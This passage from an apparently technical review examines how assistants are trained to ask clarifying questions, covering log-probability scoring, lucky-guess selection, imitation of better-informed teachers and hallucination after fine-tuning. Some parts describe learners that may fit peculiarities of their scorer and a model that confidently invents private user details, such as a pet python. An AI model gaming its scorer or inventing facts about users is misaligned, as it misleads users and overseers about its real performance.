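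Even when a conversation raises the probability of a good answer, a model may not write a better one. One example is the untrained model, which computes the scores and also wrote the answers in one of the tests. Its probability for the gold responses rose over three rounds, but its win rate reached only 57% and then fell back to 50%. This is probably because the models wrote their test answers by taking the most probable token at each step. If a conversation raises the probability of the word "Andes" from 0.0001 to 0.01, the score gains 4.6 nats, but some other word is still more probable and the answer doesn't change. With about 300 comparisons, 57% is more than two standard errors above chance, while the fall from 57% to 50% is less than two and may be noise.

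The score also doesn't show whether a learner has lost the ability to answer, because it is calculated without the learner's answer. When Andukuri and colleagues trained a learner on questions alone, its win rate fell over the rounds. In a published example, it responds to Zara's request by asking how she plans to highlight her research experience. Yet the scores for its conversations rose and were only slightly lower than with the full method.

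The score similarly diverged from answer quality in the TO-GATE preprint's experiment. The score rose with every round of training, but in the third round answer quality no longer rose with it. Dou and Liu take this as a reason to train questions and answers with separate losses. STaR-GATE used the same score and had a similar result, with its win rate peaking after two rounds while the score kept rising. Neither experiment shows why. Training may have fitted the questions to peculiarities of the scorer, or the learner may have reached the limit of what it could do with the replies.

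Agents that search documents also collect information without using it well. *CIGPO* reports an average accumulated gain of 4.06 nats for attempts that ended in a correct answer, 2.10 for attempts that ended in a wrong answer, and 2.97 for attempts that broke the required answer format. The paper cautions that a high gain may partly reflect easy questions.

### The best question for one user

The log-probability score has another weakness when a developer uses it to select training data. The ideal learner would ask the question that works best on average, given the information it has. But the filter scores each conversation against one user's gold response, so it can favour a question because of information the learner doesn't have.

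A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. There are ten equally likely types of user, and each conversation consists of one question. An open question raises the log-probability of the gold response by 2 nats for every type. The learner can also guess by asking "Are you type $k$?", which gains 3 nats if the guess is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. A guess is right one time in ten, so its average gain is

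$$0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.48 \text{ nats.}$$

The open question is four times as good as a guess on average, but a right guess scores higher than the open question. A perfect scorer would produce the same pattern, with a gain of $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for a right guess and $\ln(10/9) = 0.11$ for a wrong one.

If 20% of the learner's questions are guesses, spread evenly over the types, each sampled question has a 2% chance of being a right guess. When the developer samples $N$ questions for a user, the filter keeps a right guess if there is at least one, which has probability $1 - 0.98^N$. The table assumes that guesses are as frequent in the trained learner's questions as in its training data.

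| Questions sampled per user | Right guesses in the selected data | Average gain in the selected data | Average gain with new users after training | Right guesses selected in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.18 | 1.72 | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 2.33 | 1.49 | 49% |
| 50 | 64% | 2.64 | 1.03 | 96% |

Before training, the average gain with new users is 1.70 nats. After training on data selected from 50 samples, it falls to 1.03, even though that data looks better than data selected from ten. The developer sees guesses that nearly always succeed, but the learner picks up only the guessing and not the knowledge that made it work.

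With $m$ types, a share $g$ of guesses becomes

$$g' = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{m}\right)^N \approx \frac{gN}{m}$$

in the selected data, where the approximation holds for small $g$. Rare guesses therefore spread when the samples outnumber the types, and slowly die out otherwise. This means that a larger search for good conversations, which looks like an obvious improvement, can make the learner worse. Selecting by a judge's ratings would have the same effect if the judge also scored each conversation for a single user.

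Real questions are rarely so blunt. STaR-GATE's prompt tells the learner to ask open-ended questions, so luck is more likely to affect the choice of topic. Zara's gold response advises her to find a routine before the interview that relaxes her the way sailing does. A question about hobbies would reveal that she sails and score well for her, while many other applicants would get more from a question about the job. The filter would keep the hobby question for Zara, and the learner would train on it without access to what made it useful.

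*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) analyses the same problem in agents that imitate successful attempts. In its simplest example, one action always earns a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes earns 1 but averages −2.5. An agent that imitates all attempts that earned 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data doesn't help, because the attempts in which the gamble failed never enter the training set. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, this kind of imitation reliably reaches a goal only if the environment responds the same way in the selected data as it does in all the data. The ten-type example fails this condition, because only one guess in ten gets a "yes" overall, but practically every guess in the selected data does.

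Paster and colleagues group attempts by what the agent did and use each group's average reward. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised results from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. They mention that conversation also has this kind of randomness but didn't test it. A search turned up no measurements of the effect in dialogue.

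STaR-GATE's published results offer some indirect evidence. Its test scores come from all sampled conversations, not only the best of ten. Widespread guessing should therefore have lowered the scores, as it does in the table, but they rose. If lucky questions did any harm in those experiments, other improvements outweighed it. STaR-GATE samples only ten conversations per pair, so its results are weak evidence about larger searches.

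### Averaging over users

Putting the same question to many users before deciding whether to keep it corrects for lucky guesses. Asked of one user of each type, the open question averages 2 nats and every guess averages 0.48, so the open question always scores higher. A small random sample of users also removes most of the luck. With five users, a guess beats the open question only if at least four of them belong to the guessed type, which happens about one time in 2,000. Even with 50 candidate questions, guesses would then make up less than 0.5% of the selected data, instead of 64%.

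STaR-GATE could do this for the first question without new gold responses from the oracle, because GPT-4 has already written one to each task for 50 personas. The extra work is simulating and scoring more replies. Later questions are harder, because the average should cover only users who might have given the same replies so far. For example, "Are you an astronomer?" is a poor opening question but a sensible one after a user has mentioned telescopes. The developer has to estimate which users are still possible, which is difficult when a persona is a free-form paragraph.

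A method can calculate the average directly when its list of possibilities is limited. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) trains models to play 20 questions, in which each yes-or-no question divides the remaining candidates. With ten candidates, a question that splits them evenly gains one bit (0.69 nats), while a guess at a single candidate gains 0.47 bits (0.33 nats) on average. *CLARINET* estimates the likely reply for each candidate item and weights the candidates by their current probability. In both methods, as with Li, Chang and Garcia's teacher, a lucky reply can't raise a question's value.

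Open questions also do better than guesses in practice. In *GuessingGame* (2025), restricting a Llama model to open-ended questions raised its success rate in a guessing game from 39.4% to 97.4%. A one-standard-deviation increase in a question's estimated information gain was associated with a 43% shorter expected game.

*CLAIM* (2026) scores questions without a gold response. It has several models answer the request before and after a simulated reply to each question, groups answers with the same meaning, and keeps the question that reduces disagreement most. From its description, it seems to simulate only one reply per question. If so, a question can still win by luck because its simulated reply was unusually revealing.

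Reinforcement learning can average over users without asking each of them the same question. It adjusts the learner after every sampled question, including those that fail, so in the ten-type example its updates would reflect that guesses do worse than the open question nine times out of ten. Andukuri and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as another way to optimise their objective. The weakness therefore comes from keeping only the best conversation, not from the average score itself.

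Training against the worst conversation, as TO-GATE does, should also help. With ten samples per user in the example, the worst question would be a wrong guess 86% of the time. Pairs of a right and a wrong guess would roughly cancel out over many users, and most of the other pairs would rank the open question above a guess. TO-GATE's first stage still fine-tunes on the best conversation alone, so that stage would introduce the problem and later training would correct it. Dou and Liu didn't design the method for this purpose or test it for this effect.

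### Rewards from reference answers

Since 2025, several reinforcement-learning methods have used the probability of a known answer as a reward. When every attempt at a task fails, an ordinary reward for success is the same for all of them, but a change in probability can still show which attempt came closer. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies this to search agents, rewarding each turn by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a known answer and instead rewards a question if the reply changes what the agent does next. The methods differ in which model's probabilities they use and what they compare them with.

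| Source | Text whose probability counts | Scoring model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | Gold response | Frozen untrained model | Other conversations with the same user |
| Wang and colleagues | Correct answer | The learner | The same attempt one turn earlier |
| Deng and colleagues | The user's true goal | The learner | The same context before the question |
| Li, Wu and Meng | Correct answer | Frozen reference model | The same conversation without the latest reply |
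| Kong and colleagues | The learner's own next action | The learner | The same conversation with the reply masked |

Using logarithms is important when the reference answer is long. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares probability and log-probability rewards and finds that only log-probability rewards work well in all its settings. On long answers, plain-probability methods stop improving because the probability of reproducing the reference is practically zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For Zara's two conversations, whose log-probabilities were −210 and −198 for 150 tokens, the means would be 0.247 and 0.267.

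The logarithm gives too much weight to lucky guesses when the reference contains private details. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 nats to the score, while raising another's from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6. A lucky question about an obscure detail in the persona can therefore count for more than several sensible questions that make good advice more likely. The problem is smaller in mathematics. *GeneralThinker* (2026) rewards the log-probability of the true answer after the model's reasoning, and a short answer that follows from the problem contains nothing private about the reader.

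Li, Wu and Meng's reward, called counterfactual information gain, comes closest to STaR-GATE's score. If $h_{\le t}$ is the conversation up to turn $t$ and $u_t$ the latest reply, the reward before scaling is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t} \setminus u_t).$$

Both versions keep the question and only the second drops the reply, so the effect of the question's own wording largely cancels. "Are you an astrophysicist?" makes the word "astrophysicist" more probable even before Zara replies, and STaR-GATE's score would count that increase. Removing only the reply creates a different risk, because a wrong guess can mislead the scorer, and the user's "no" then raises the score just by correcting that error.

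Li, Wu and Meng also limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 nats. In the ten-type example, this would reduce the gain for a right guess from 3 nats to 2, so it would no longer score higher than the open question. The limit would therefore protect against luck here, though they don't present it that way. A second reward adds 0.3 if the learner seeks clarification of an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 if it fails to do so or asks about a clear one.

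On questions about financial tables, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached a word-overlap score of 0.795, compared with 0.581 after fine-tuning alone. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones, whereas the model trained with fine-tuning alone never asked. Without the information reward, answers that followed a clarification got worse. The missing information in this test is usually a specific fact, such as which year the user means, so the result may not apply to advice that depends on a whole persona.

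Deng and colleagues found that when a simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the learner can earn a high reward without learning what to ask. So they trained with a stricter user that reveals information only in response to specific, relevant questions. STaR-GATE's simulated user is not instructed to withhold information in this way, so STaR-GATE may score vague questions too highly.

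The agent handles customer requests in retail and airline tasks. The trained questioner raised its success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, or about two more successes in 115 retail tasks and one or two in 50 airline tasks. A version whose reward didn't subtract the log-probability measured before the question reached only 12.8%. The subtraction should make no difference, because the subtracted value is the same for every question in a given context and the training method compares each reward with the average for that context. The gap may be due to noise or to a detail of the training that the formula doesn't show.

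Kong and colleagues use a reward that needs no oracle, and hidden preferences affect it only through the user's replies. They prove that its expected value equals the mutual information between the reply and the agent's next action. Their proof uses the agent's average behaviour over all possible replies as the baseline, but in their experiments they compute the baseline by replacing the reply with the text "No information found". Ignoring the effect of averaging over tokens, the expected reward also includes the KL divergence between these baselines if they differ.

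A second theorem states how much information an agent needs in order to identify one of $M$ equally likely intentions with an error rate of at most $\delta$:

$$\text{information} \ge \log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

Here $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. For ten intentions and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 1.76 nats, compared with 0.33 nats from guessing a single intention.

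Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic open ones, so the learner didn't earn its rewards mainly by inviting users to talk at length. But rewarding information alone improved task performance only a little. When Kong and colleagues removed the reward for success, the average result of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.455 to 0.312, compared with 0.267 for the untrained model.

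## What happens when the learner is trained on the oracle's own answers?

STaR-GATE trains the learner on its own answers. In an ablation, Andukuri and colleagues trained it instead on the gold response, a more obvious choice because it suits the user better. The log-probability score ended slightly higher than with the full method, but the win rate fell below 50% and then settled at 50%, so the judge ended up rating the learner's answers no better than the untrained model's.

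### A better score with worse answers

These results are compatible because the frozen scorer never reads the learner's answer and the judge never reads the conversation. A learner can therefore ask good questions and then write a poor answer.

The score comes from the untrained model, so any real gain must come from the learner's conversations. Andukuri and colleagues expected a higher score because the learner practises writing gold responses, but that would explain only a rise in the learner's own probabilities. Gold responses are full of hobbies and life stories, and training on them may have changed what the learner asks about. In the published example, it asks Zara what she enjoys doing in her free time, and she mentions sailing, which also appears in her gold response. The learner trained with the full method doesn't ask about free time in its own example. However, one conversation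 is weak evidence, and the difference in score was small.

Andukuri and colleagues blame the win rate on invented details in the answers. The judge is given the persona, so it can detect when an answer gives Zara a pet she doesn't have. However, the paper shows one such answer and doesn't report how many others contain invented details. Length may also have contributed. Gold responses have at most ten sentences, while the untrained model gave Zara ten tips with explanations. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study of factual accuracy in training, notes that standard reward functions often favour longer, more detailed answers. GPT-4, as the judge, may favour them too.

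### Zara's python

In the example, Zara says she has a background in astrophysics and works in the Andes. She learned to sail from her father in a small coastal town in Croatia, and she finds it calming. The learner's advice mixes these facts with others.

| Claim in the advice | Did Zara say it? | Is it in her persona? |
|---|---|---|
| She is an astrophysicist | Yes | Yes |
| She went from a coastal town in Croatia to the Andes | Yes | Yes |
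| She is determined and adaptable | No, but her career suggests it | No, but her career suggests it |
| She is a writer | No | No |
| She has a pet python called Nimbus | No | No |

The last two claims are unsupported, and they aren't true of Zara either. The learner had no access to the oracle's knowledge of her and did not guess it. It learned to mention private facts without a source for them. It didn't even use a suitable fact she had just supplied. Where her gold response mentions sailing, the learner's advice is to practise her interview answers with the python.

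The paper doesn't trace where the writer and the python came from. The learner may have picked them up from other users' training data. In the published personas, June has a cat called Monet and Reece writes crime novels. If a training persona owned a python called Nimbus, the snake could have appeared in gold responses to many of that persona's 250 tasks. The learner always took the most probable token in its test answers, so "python" was its likeliest pet for Zara, which would be odd if it had never trained on one. Searching the training data for "Nimbus" would show whether the snake came from there.

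*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that suggests a possible mechanism. After a model learned the answers to new factual questions, the words in those answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. In the same way, a model could mention one user's pet when advising another user, although the earlier work used factual questions rather than personas.

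### Forgetting how to answer

The opposite ablation leaves answers out of the training text altogether. The win rate falls here too, and the learner responds to Zara's request with more questions, even though she has already told it about her research, her work in the Andes and her sailing. Its reply mentions all three and contains no personal details that she didn't provide, so this is forgetting rather than leakage. The learner lost the ability to answer because its training text no longer included answers.

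| Answer in the training text | Score | Win rate | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own | Rises | Peaks at 72% | Advice based on what Zara said |
| Gold response | Rises, slightly higher | Falls, then settles at 50% | Advice with invented facts |
| None | Rises, slightly lower | Falls over the rounds | More questions, no advice |

Any competent answer in the training text, including the gold response, would probably prevent the forgetting. So the reason response regularization uses the learner's own answer is to limit leakage.

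### Summaries that add to the article

Researchers met a similar problem in automatic summarization before anyone trained assistants on personas. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied models trained on BBC articles. The target, the text a model learns to reproduce, was the introductory sentence a journalist wrote for each article. Like the oracle, the journalists knew more than the model's input contained.

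Three trained annotators checked summaries of 500 articles, and a word counted as unsupported only if all three marked it. By this standard, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences and between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries from four models contained something the article didn't support. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of even the best model's unsupported content was false. Another model, given an article about Zac Goldsmith becoming the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the election.

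The similar percentages suggest that the models learned to add facts from sentences that added facts, but the study has no comparison model trained on clean summaries. Between 16.9% and 19.9% of the models' summaries misrepresented information in the article, compared with 7.4% of the journalists' sentences. Maynez and colleagues conclude that the training data is not the only cause of the models' errors. The best model had first trained on a large body of general text, and 34.7% of its summaries were supported by the article or otherwise true, compared with 27.3% for the next best model. All these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

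### Copying someone who knows more

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gave a general argument for why this kind of training should produce confident inventions. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, as fine-tuning does. Suppose the demonstrator knows a fact $h$ that the model can't see. The model learns the overall distribution of the demonstrator's text $x$:

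$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ at random, according to its probability, and then writing as though it were known. In the interview example, suppose that Zara has not mentioned a hobby, that ten hobbies are equally likely, and that every gold response refers to the user's hobby. A learner that imitates these responses perfectly matches the frequencies in its training data, but it names a hobby every time and is wrong nine times in ten. The oracle knew the hobby, so the gold responses express no uncertainty about it for the learner to copy.

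The argument also applies to asking questions, because a well-informed person seldom needs to ask, and a model that imitates this person asks too rarely given what the model itself knows. The gold-response ablation avoids this part of the problem because the learner still trains on questions it asked itself. If a developer trained only on gold responses, which contain no questions, the learner would probably also stop asking.

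Leo Gao considers this failure especially dangerous because when the developer forgets to supply a fact, the model guesses it without showing that it has guessed. In theory, the developer could solve the problem by supplying everything the demonstrator knows, but people leave too much unsaid for this to be practical. Gao expects reinforcement learning to push models towards the right level of confidence, because overconfidence lowers reward, though a badly designed reward creates problems of its own. If the model instead knows more than the demonstrator, it may gather information and then ignore it, which wastes effort but is usually less dangerous.

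### Tests on facts about the world

The pilot experiment by Lin and colleagues resembles the gold-response ablation most closely. They gave Llama 2 7B access to retrieved documents and had it write biographies of 500 people. They then fine-tuned the same model, without the documents, to write those biographies. In tests on 183 other people, the average share of correct claims was:

| Model | Correct claims |
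|---|---|
| Untrained, with documents | 55.4% |
| Untrained, without documents | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with documents | 35.7% |
| Further trained to prefer those biographies to its own | 23.5% |

The model trained on the more accurate text was the less accurate one. With ordinary fine-tuning the difference was only 2.2 points, which could be partly chance in a test of this size. The damage was much greater with direct preference optimization, the pairwise method that TO-GATE uses, when the biography written with documents was the preferred text in each pair and the model's own was the rejected one. The resulting model averaged 34.9 errors per biography, up from 23.7. This is a reason not to use gold responses as the winning answers in preference training. TO-GATE doesn't do this, because the learner writes both answers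 in each pair.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, isolated the effect of unfamiliar facts with short factual questions. They called a fact unknown if PaLM 2-S, a Google model, never produced it in 170 attempts. They then varied the share of unknown facts in training sets of a fixed size, and tested the model on other questions. If $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer correctly, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, test accuracy in percent approximately followed

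$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}.$$

Learning the unknown facts therefore hurt the model about as much as learning the known ones helped it. When the model was trained only on unknown facts until it had memorized them, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before training was just 55.8%. The harm extended to types of question that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers without any basis in its knowledge.

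Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of the harm, so the harm came mostly from the answers rather than the questions. In a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, long training lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. After the replacement, the model answered a little over half of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long the training lasted.

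A newer experiment with long answers supports this. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the answers in an instruction dataset into single claims and quizzed the untrained Qwen3 4B on each one. They then built three training sets with different shares of claims that the model knew. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The trained models wrote biographies of 500 people:

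| Known claims in training | Correct claims in the biographies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. Its caution also left it with fewer correct claims, 2,679 in total compared with 4,268 for the model trained on half known and half unknown claims. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset.

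Becker and colleagues also tested public versions of OLMo 3 7B saved after successive training stages. The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after fine-tuning to 51.8% after reinforcement learning, and refusals rose from 9 to 229. This fits Leo Gao's expectation about reinforcement learning, but most of the new refusals appeared during the preference training between those two stages, and the stages also differed in other ways.

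### When the training does no harm

Training on unknown facts doesn't always make a model worse. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when validation accuracy was highest, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference.

Stopping training early may do less to prevent memorization in a persona-trained learner than in one trained on trivia. A trivia fact appears once in each pass through the data, while a persona's most striking details can recur in gold responses to many tasks. The learner could therefore memorize a detail such as June's cat long before it would memorize an obscure place name.

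Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, question whether models learn to answer without a basis. They first reproduced the earlier harm in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy on known facts outside the training data fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. They then trained on made-up facts about made-up places, some with plausible names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". If practice at giving baseless answers were the cause, both kinds should do similar harm. The model lost more of its old knowledge as the number of new facts about plausibly named places grew, but it lost almost none when the places had random codes, even after a million new facts.

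They attribute the harm to interference, in which a new fact about something that resembles a city disturbs what the model has stored about real cities. The harm also shrank to about two points when training penalized the model for drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself. They call this self-distillation, but unlike the teacher in on-policy self-distillation, the frozen copy has no privileged information. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, also preserved old knowledge, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts.

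This weakens the 2024 study as evidence that fine-tuning teaches models a general tendency to make things up. It doesn't explain Zara's python, because Kaplan and colleagues count facts that the model used to get right, and no model ever had information about whether Zara had a pet. Interference might even contribute to such errors. To the learner, Zara resembles the training users much more than "Loc_fcfb42" resembles Milan, so it could mix up their details with hers.

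Training on a model's own answers does not guarantee accuracy either. Becker and colleagues tested the approach of Lin and colleagues, which replaces human answers to factual requests with the model's own. It scored 33.4 on biographies, against 34.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, because the untrained model's answers contained mistakes that training then reinforced. STaR-GATE's self-written answers carry the same risk, although none of their mistakes would come from the hidden persona.

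## Why does copying a better-informed teacher fail?

A learner can copy its teacher as well as its own information allows and still do badly. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that when several situations look the same to the learner, the best possible copy behaves like the average of what the teacher would do in them. Their experiments use agents that move through simulated spaces, but the proof applies to any learner that chooses among a finite set of actions, including an assistant choosing its next token.

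### The average of the teacher's behaviour

Let $s$ be the full situation, which the teacher sees, and $o = f(s)$ the part of it that the learner sees. The teacher takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_{\text{teach}}(a \mid s)$. The best copy is then

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teach}}(a \mid S) \,\big|\, f(S) = o\big] = \sum_{s:\, f(s) = o} P(s \mid o)\, \pi_{\text{teach}}(a \mid s).$$

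For an assistant, $o$ is the request and the conversation so far, and the sum runs over all the personas that fit them. Leo Gao's formula for imitated text, described in the previous section, has the same form.

The learner must give the same action probabilities in all situations that look alike to it. Its training loss, the average of $-\log \pi_{\text{copy}}$ over the teacher's actions, therefore depends on the teacher only through the teacher's average behaviour in those situations. This loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities equal that average. The result assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any function of $o$, so a bigger model or a larger dataset would only bring the copy closer to the average.

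Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a corridor. The agent starts at position 0, and the goal is equally likely to be at $-N$ or $N$. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight there. The learner remembers its own moves but sees only $i$ squares in each direction. Until it sees an end, the goal is equally likely to be on either side in situations that look the same to it, so it learns to step left or right at random. A sensible agent with the same limited view would pick one direction, walk until it saw the end, and turn back if the goal wasn't there.

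The gap between the copy and the sensible searcher grows quickly with distance. For $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, the teacher needs 10 steps, the searcher averages 19, and the copy averages 91, including 81 steps of wandering before it sees an end. If the corridor is twice as long, the searcher averages 39 steps and the copy 381.

Weihs and colleagues use "imitation gap" to mean the difference in behaviour, not the resulting loss in performance. Part of the loss in the corridor is unavoidable, because no agent with the learner's eyesight could match the teacher's 10 steps. The avoidable part is the difference between 91 and 19 steps.

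### The oracle never asks

Suppose users ask an assistant for a dinner recipe, and half of them are vegetarian. The right kind of recipe scores 1 and the wrong kind scores 0. The assistant can first ask about the user's diet, but this subtracts 0.1 from the score because it takes the user's time. The oracle is given the persona, so it provides the right recipe immediately and scores 1.

A perfect copy of the teacher gives each kind of recipe half the time, whatever the user eats, and scores 0.5. A model that asks first scores 0.9. The copy never asks because it averages two behaviours, neither of which includes a question.

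The result depends on how evenly the users are divided. With a larger majority, a learner can do better by always choosing the most probable recipe instead of sampling from its probabilities. If the majority is large enough, asking a question is no longer worthwhile.

| Share of vegetarians | Copy that samples | Copy that picks the likelier recipe | Model that asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
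| 80% | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If 95% of users are vegetarian, the assistant should just give a vegetarian recipe, but if only 80% are, it should ask. The oracle behaves the same way in every row, so its demonstrations don't show at what percentage the assistant should switch from asking to answering.

The copy does use preferences that the user reveals. If a user mentions being vegetarian in the request, only vegetarian personas remain in the average, and the copy gives the right recipe. STaR-GATE's learner can still learn to ask about preferences, because it trains on its own questions instead of copying the oracle.

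### Following the reward where copying fails

Weihs and colleagues tested the problem in a game with four doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a ten-digit code. Each digit is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 59,049 possible codes, but the correct one never changes. Of the other three doors, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows where the 2 is and opens that door. A learner that copies the teacher perfectly but doesn't know where the 2 is picks one of the three at random and averages −0.67. Its best option is to enter the code.

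In the experiment, the best imitation method scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, presumably because it learned to avoid the dangerous doors but never found the code. Standard combinations of the two scored at most −0.17.

Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It trains an additional, purely imitating copy and measures how far the teacher's behaviour lies from that copy's in each situation. Where the two agree, the learner imitates the teacher, and where they differ, it follows the reward:

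$$L = w \, L_{\text{imitation}} + (1 - w)\, L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teach}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{copy}})}$$

In the recipe case, the teacher puts all its probability on one option at the first turn, while the copy splits its probability evenly between two, so the divergence is $\ln 2$. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight on imitation is $2^{-5}$, or about 3%, and the reward determines whether the learner asks. After the user answers, the teacher and the copy agree, so the weight is 1 and the learner can imitate the teacher's recipe in full.

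ADVISOR's advantage was less clear in a more realistic task, finding a given type of object in a simulated home. Imitation alone, which copied an expert that knew the shortest path, succeeded in only 13.6% of attempts, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning alone and 29.9% for ADVISOR. ADVISOR learned faster, succeeding in 22.7% of attempts after a tenth of the training, when reinforcement learning succeeded in 11.1%, but it had lost that lead by the end. Weihs and colleagues did not test the method on language, where a developer would also need a reward that reflects what the user wanted.

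In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, a learner did almost as well as possible when its teacher could see exactly as far as the learner could, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The largest gaps did not always give the worst results, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide to how badly the learner will do.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

After guessing, the learner can treat its own guess as information about the user. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every opened box in the training data contains the prize. When the model must choose for itself, it opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the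 prize is inside, although the true probability is one half.

The error lies in how the model updates its beliefs. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ an action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. After watching an expert, the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor belongs there because the expert's choice depends on $\theta$. If the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$, the choice is no evidence, and the factor has to go:

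$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causation, marks an action as an outside intervention rather than evidence. A model trained only to continue expert records learns the first formula and applies it to its own actions.

Ortega and colleagues simulated the consequences with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model imitating this expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the loss should reduce the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's therefore multiplies the odds by $6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$ and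 becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

In two of the three published runs with this error, the model settled on a wrong machine. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In all three runs with the correct update, it mostly played the best machine by the end. These six runs only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation explains it.

The same can happen within an assistant's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training texts come from an oracle and the phrase "as a vegetarian" is 99 times as common in answers to vegetarians as in answers to others. A learner that knows nothing about the user, and so starts at a 50% chance that the user is vegetarian, happens to write the phrase. The user then mentions a weekend barbecue, which a meat-eater is four times as likely to do. The learner's estimate should fall to 20%. If it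 counts its own phrase as evidence, its estimate rises to 96%, and it may go on to suggest iron supplements. Each detail the learner invents makes it more likely to add others that fit. The learner that invented a python for Zara and then advised her to practise her interview answers with it may have made this kind of error, though one example can't show that.

The effect is small when the user has already said enough to make their preferences clear, because the learner's own words then add little information. It should be worst in short conversations with vague requests. Ortega and colleagues did not measure it in a language model. Their paper opens with a made-up conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has corrected it.

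Their remedy is to let the learner act and then have the expert show what it would have done at the same point. Training penalises the learner when it gave the expert's action a low probability. The learner's histories then contain its own mistakes followed by the expert's corrections, so it learns that its earlier actions are not evidence about the hidden fact.

Recorded demonstrations can't supply this correction. If the learner's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer fits. Another record that starts with the learner's action doesn't help either, because it may come from a case with a different hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. Unlike transcripts of human advisers with their clients, simulated users let a developer avoid the problem, because the oracle can reread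 the same persona and respond to whatever the learner has written.

However, correcting the delusion would not teach the learner to ask. In the recipe case, the oracle would still recommend a recipe in the first turn, and the learner would still average over the two kinds.

### What learning from its own attempts can achieve

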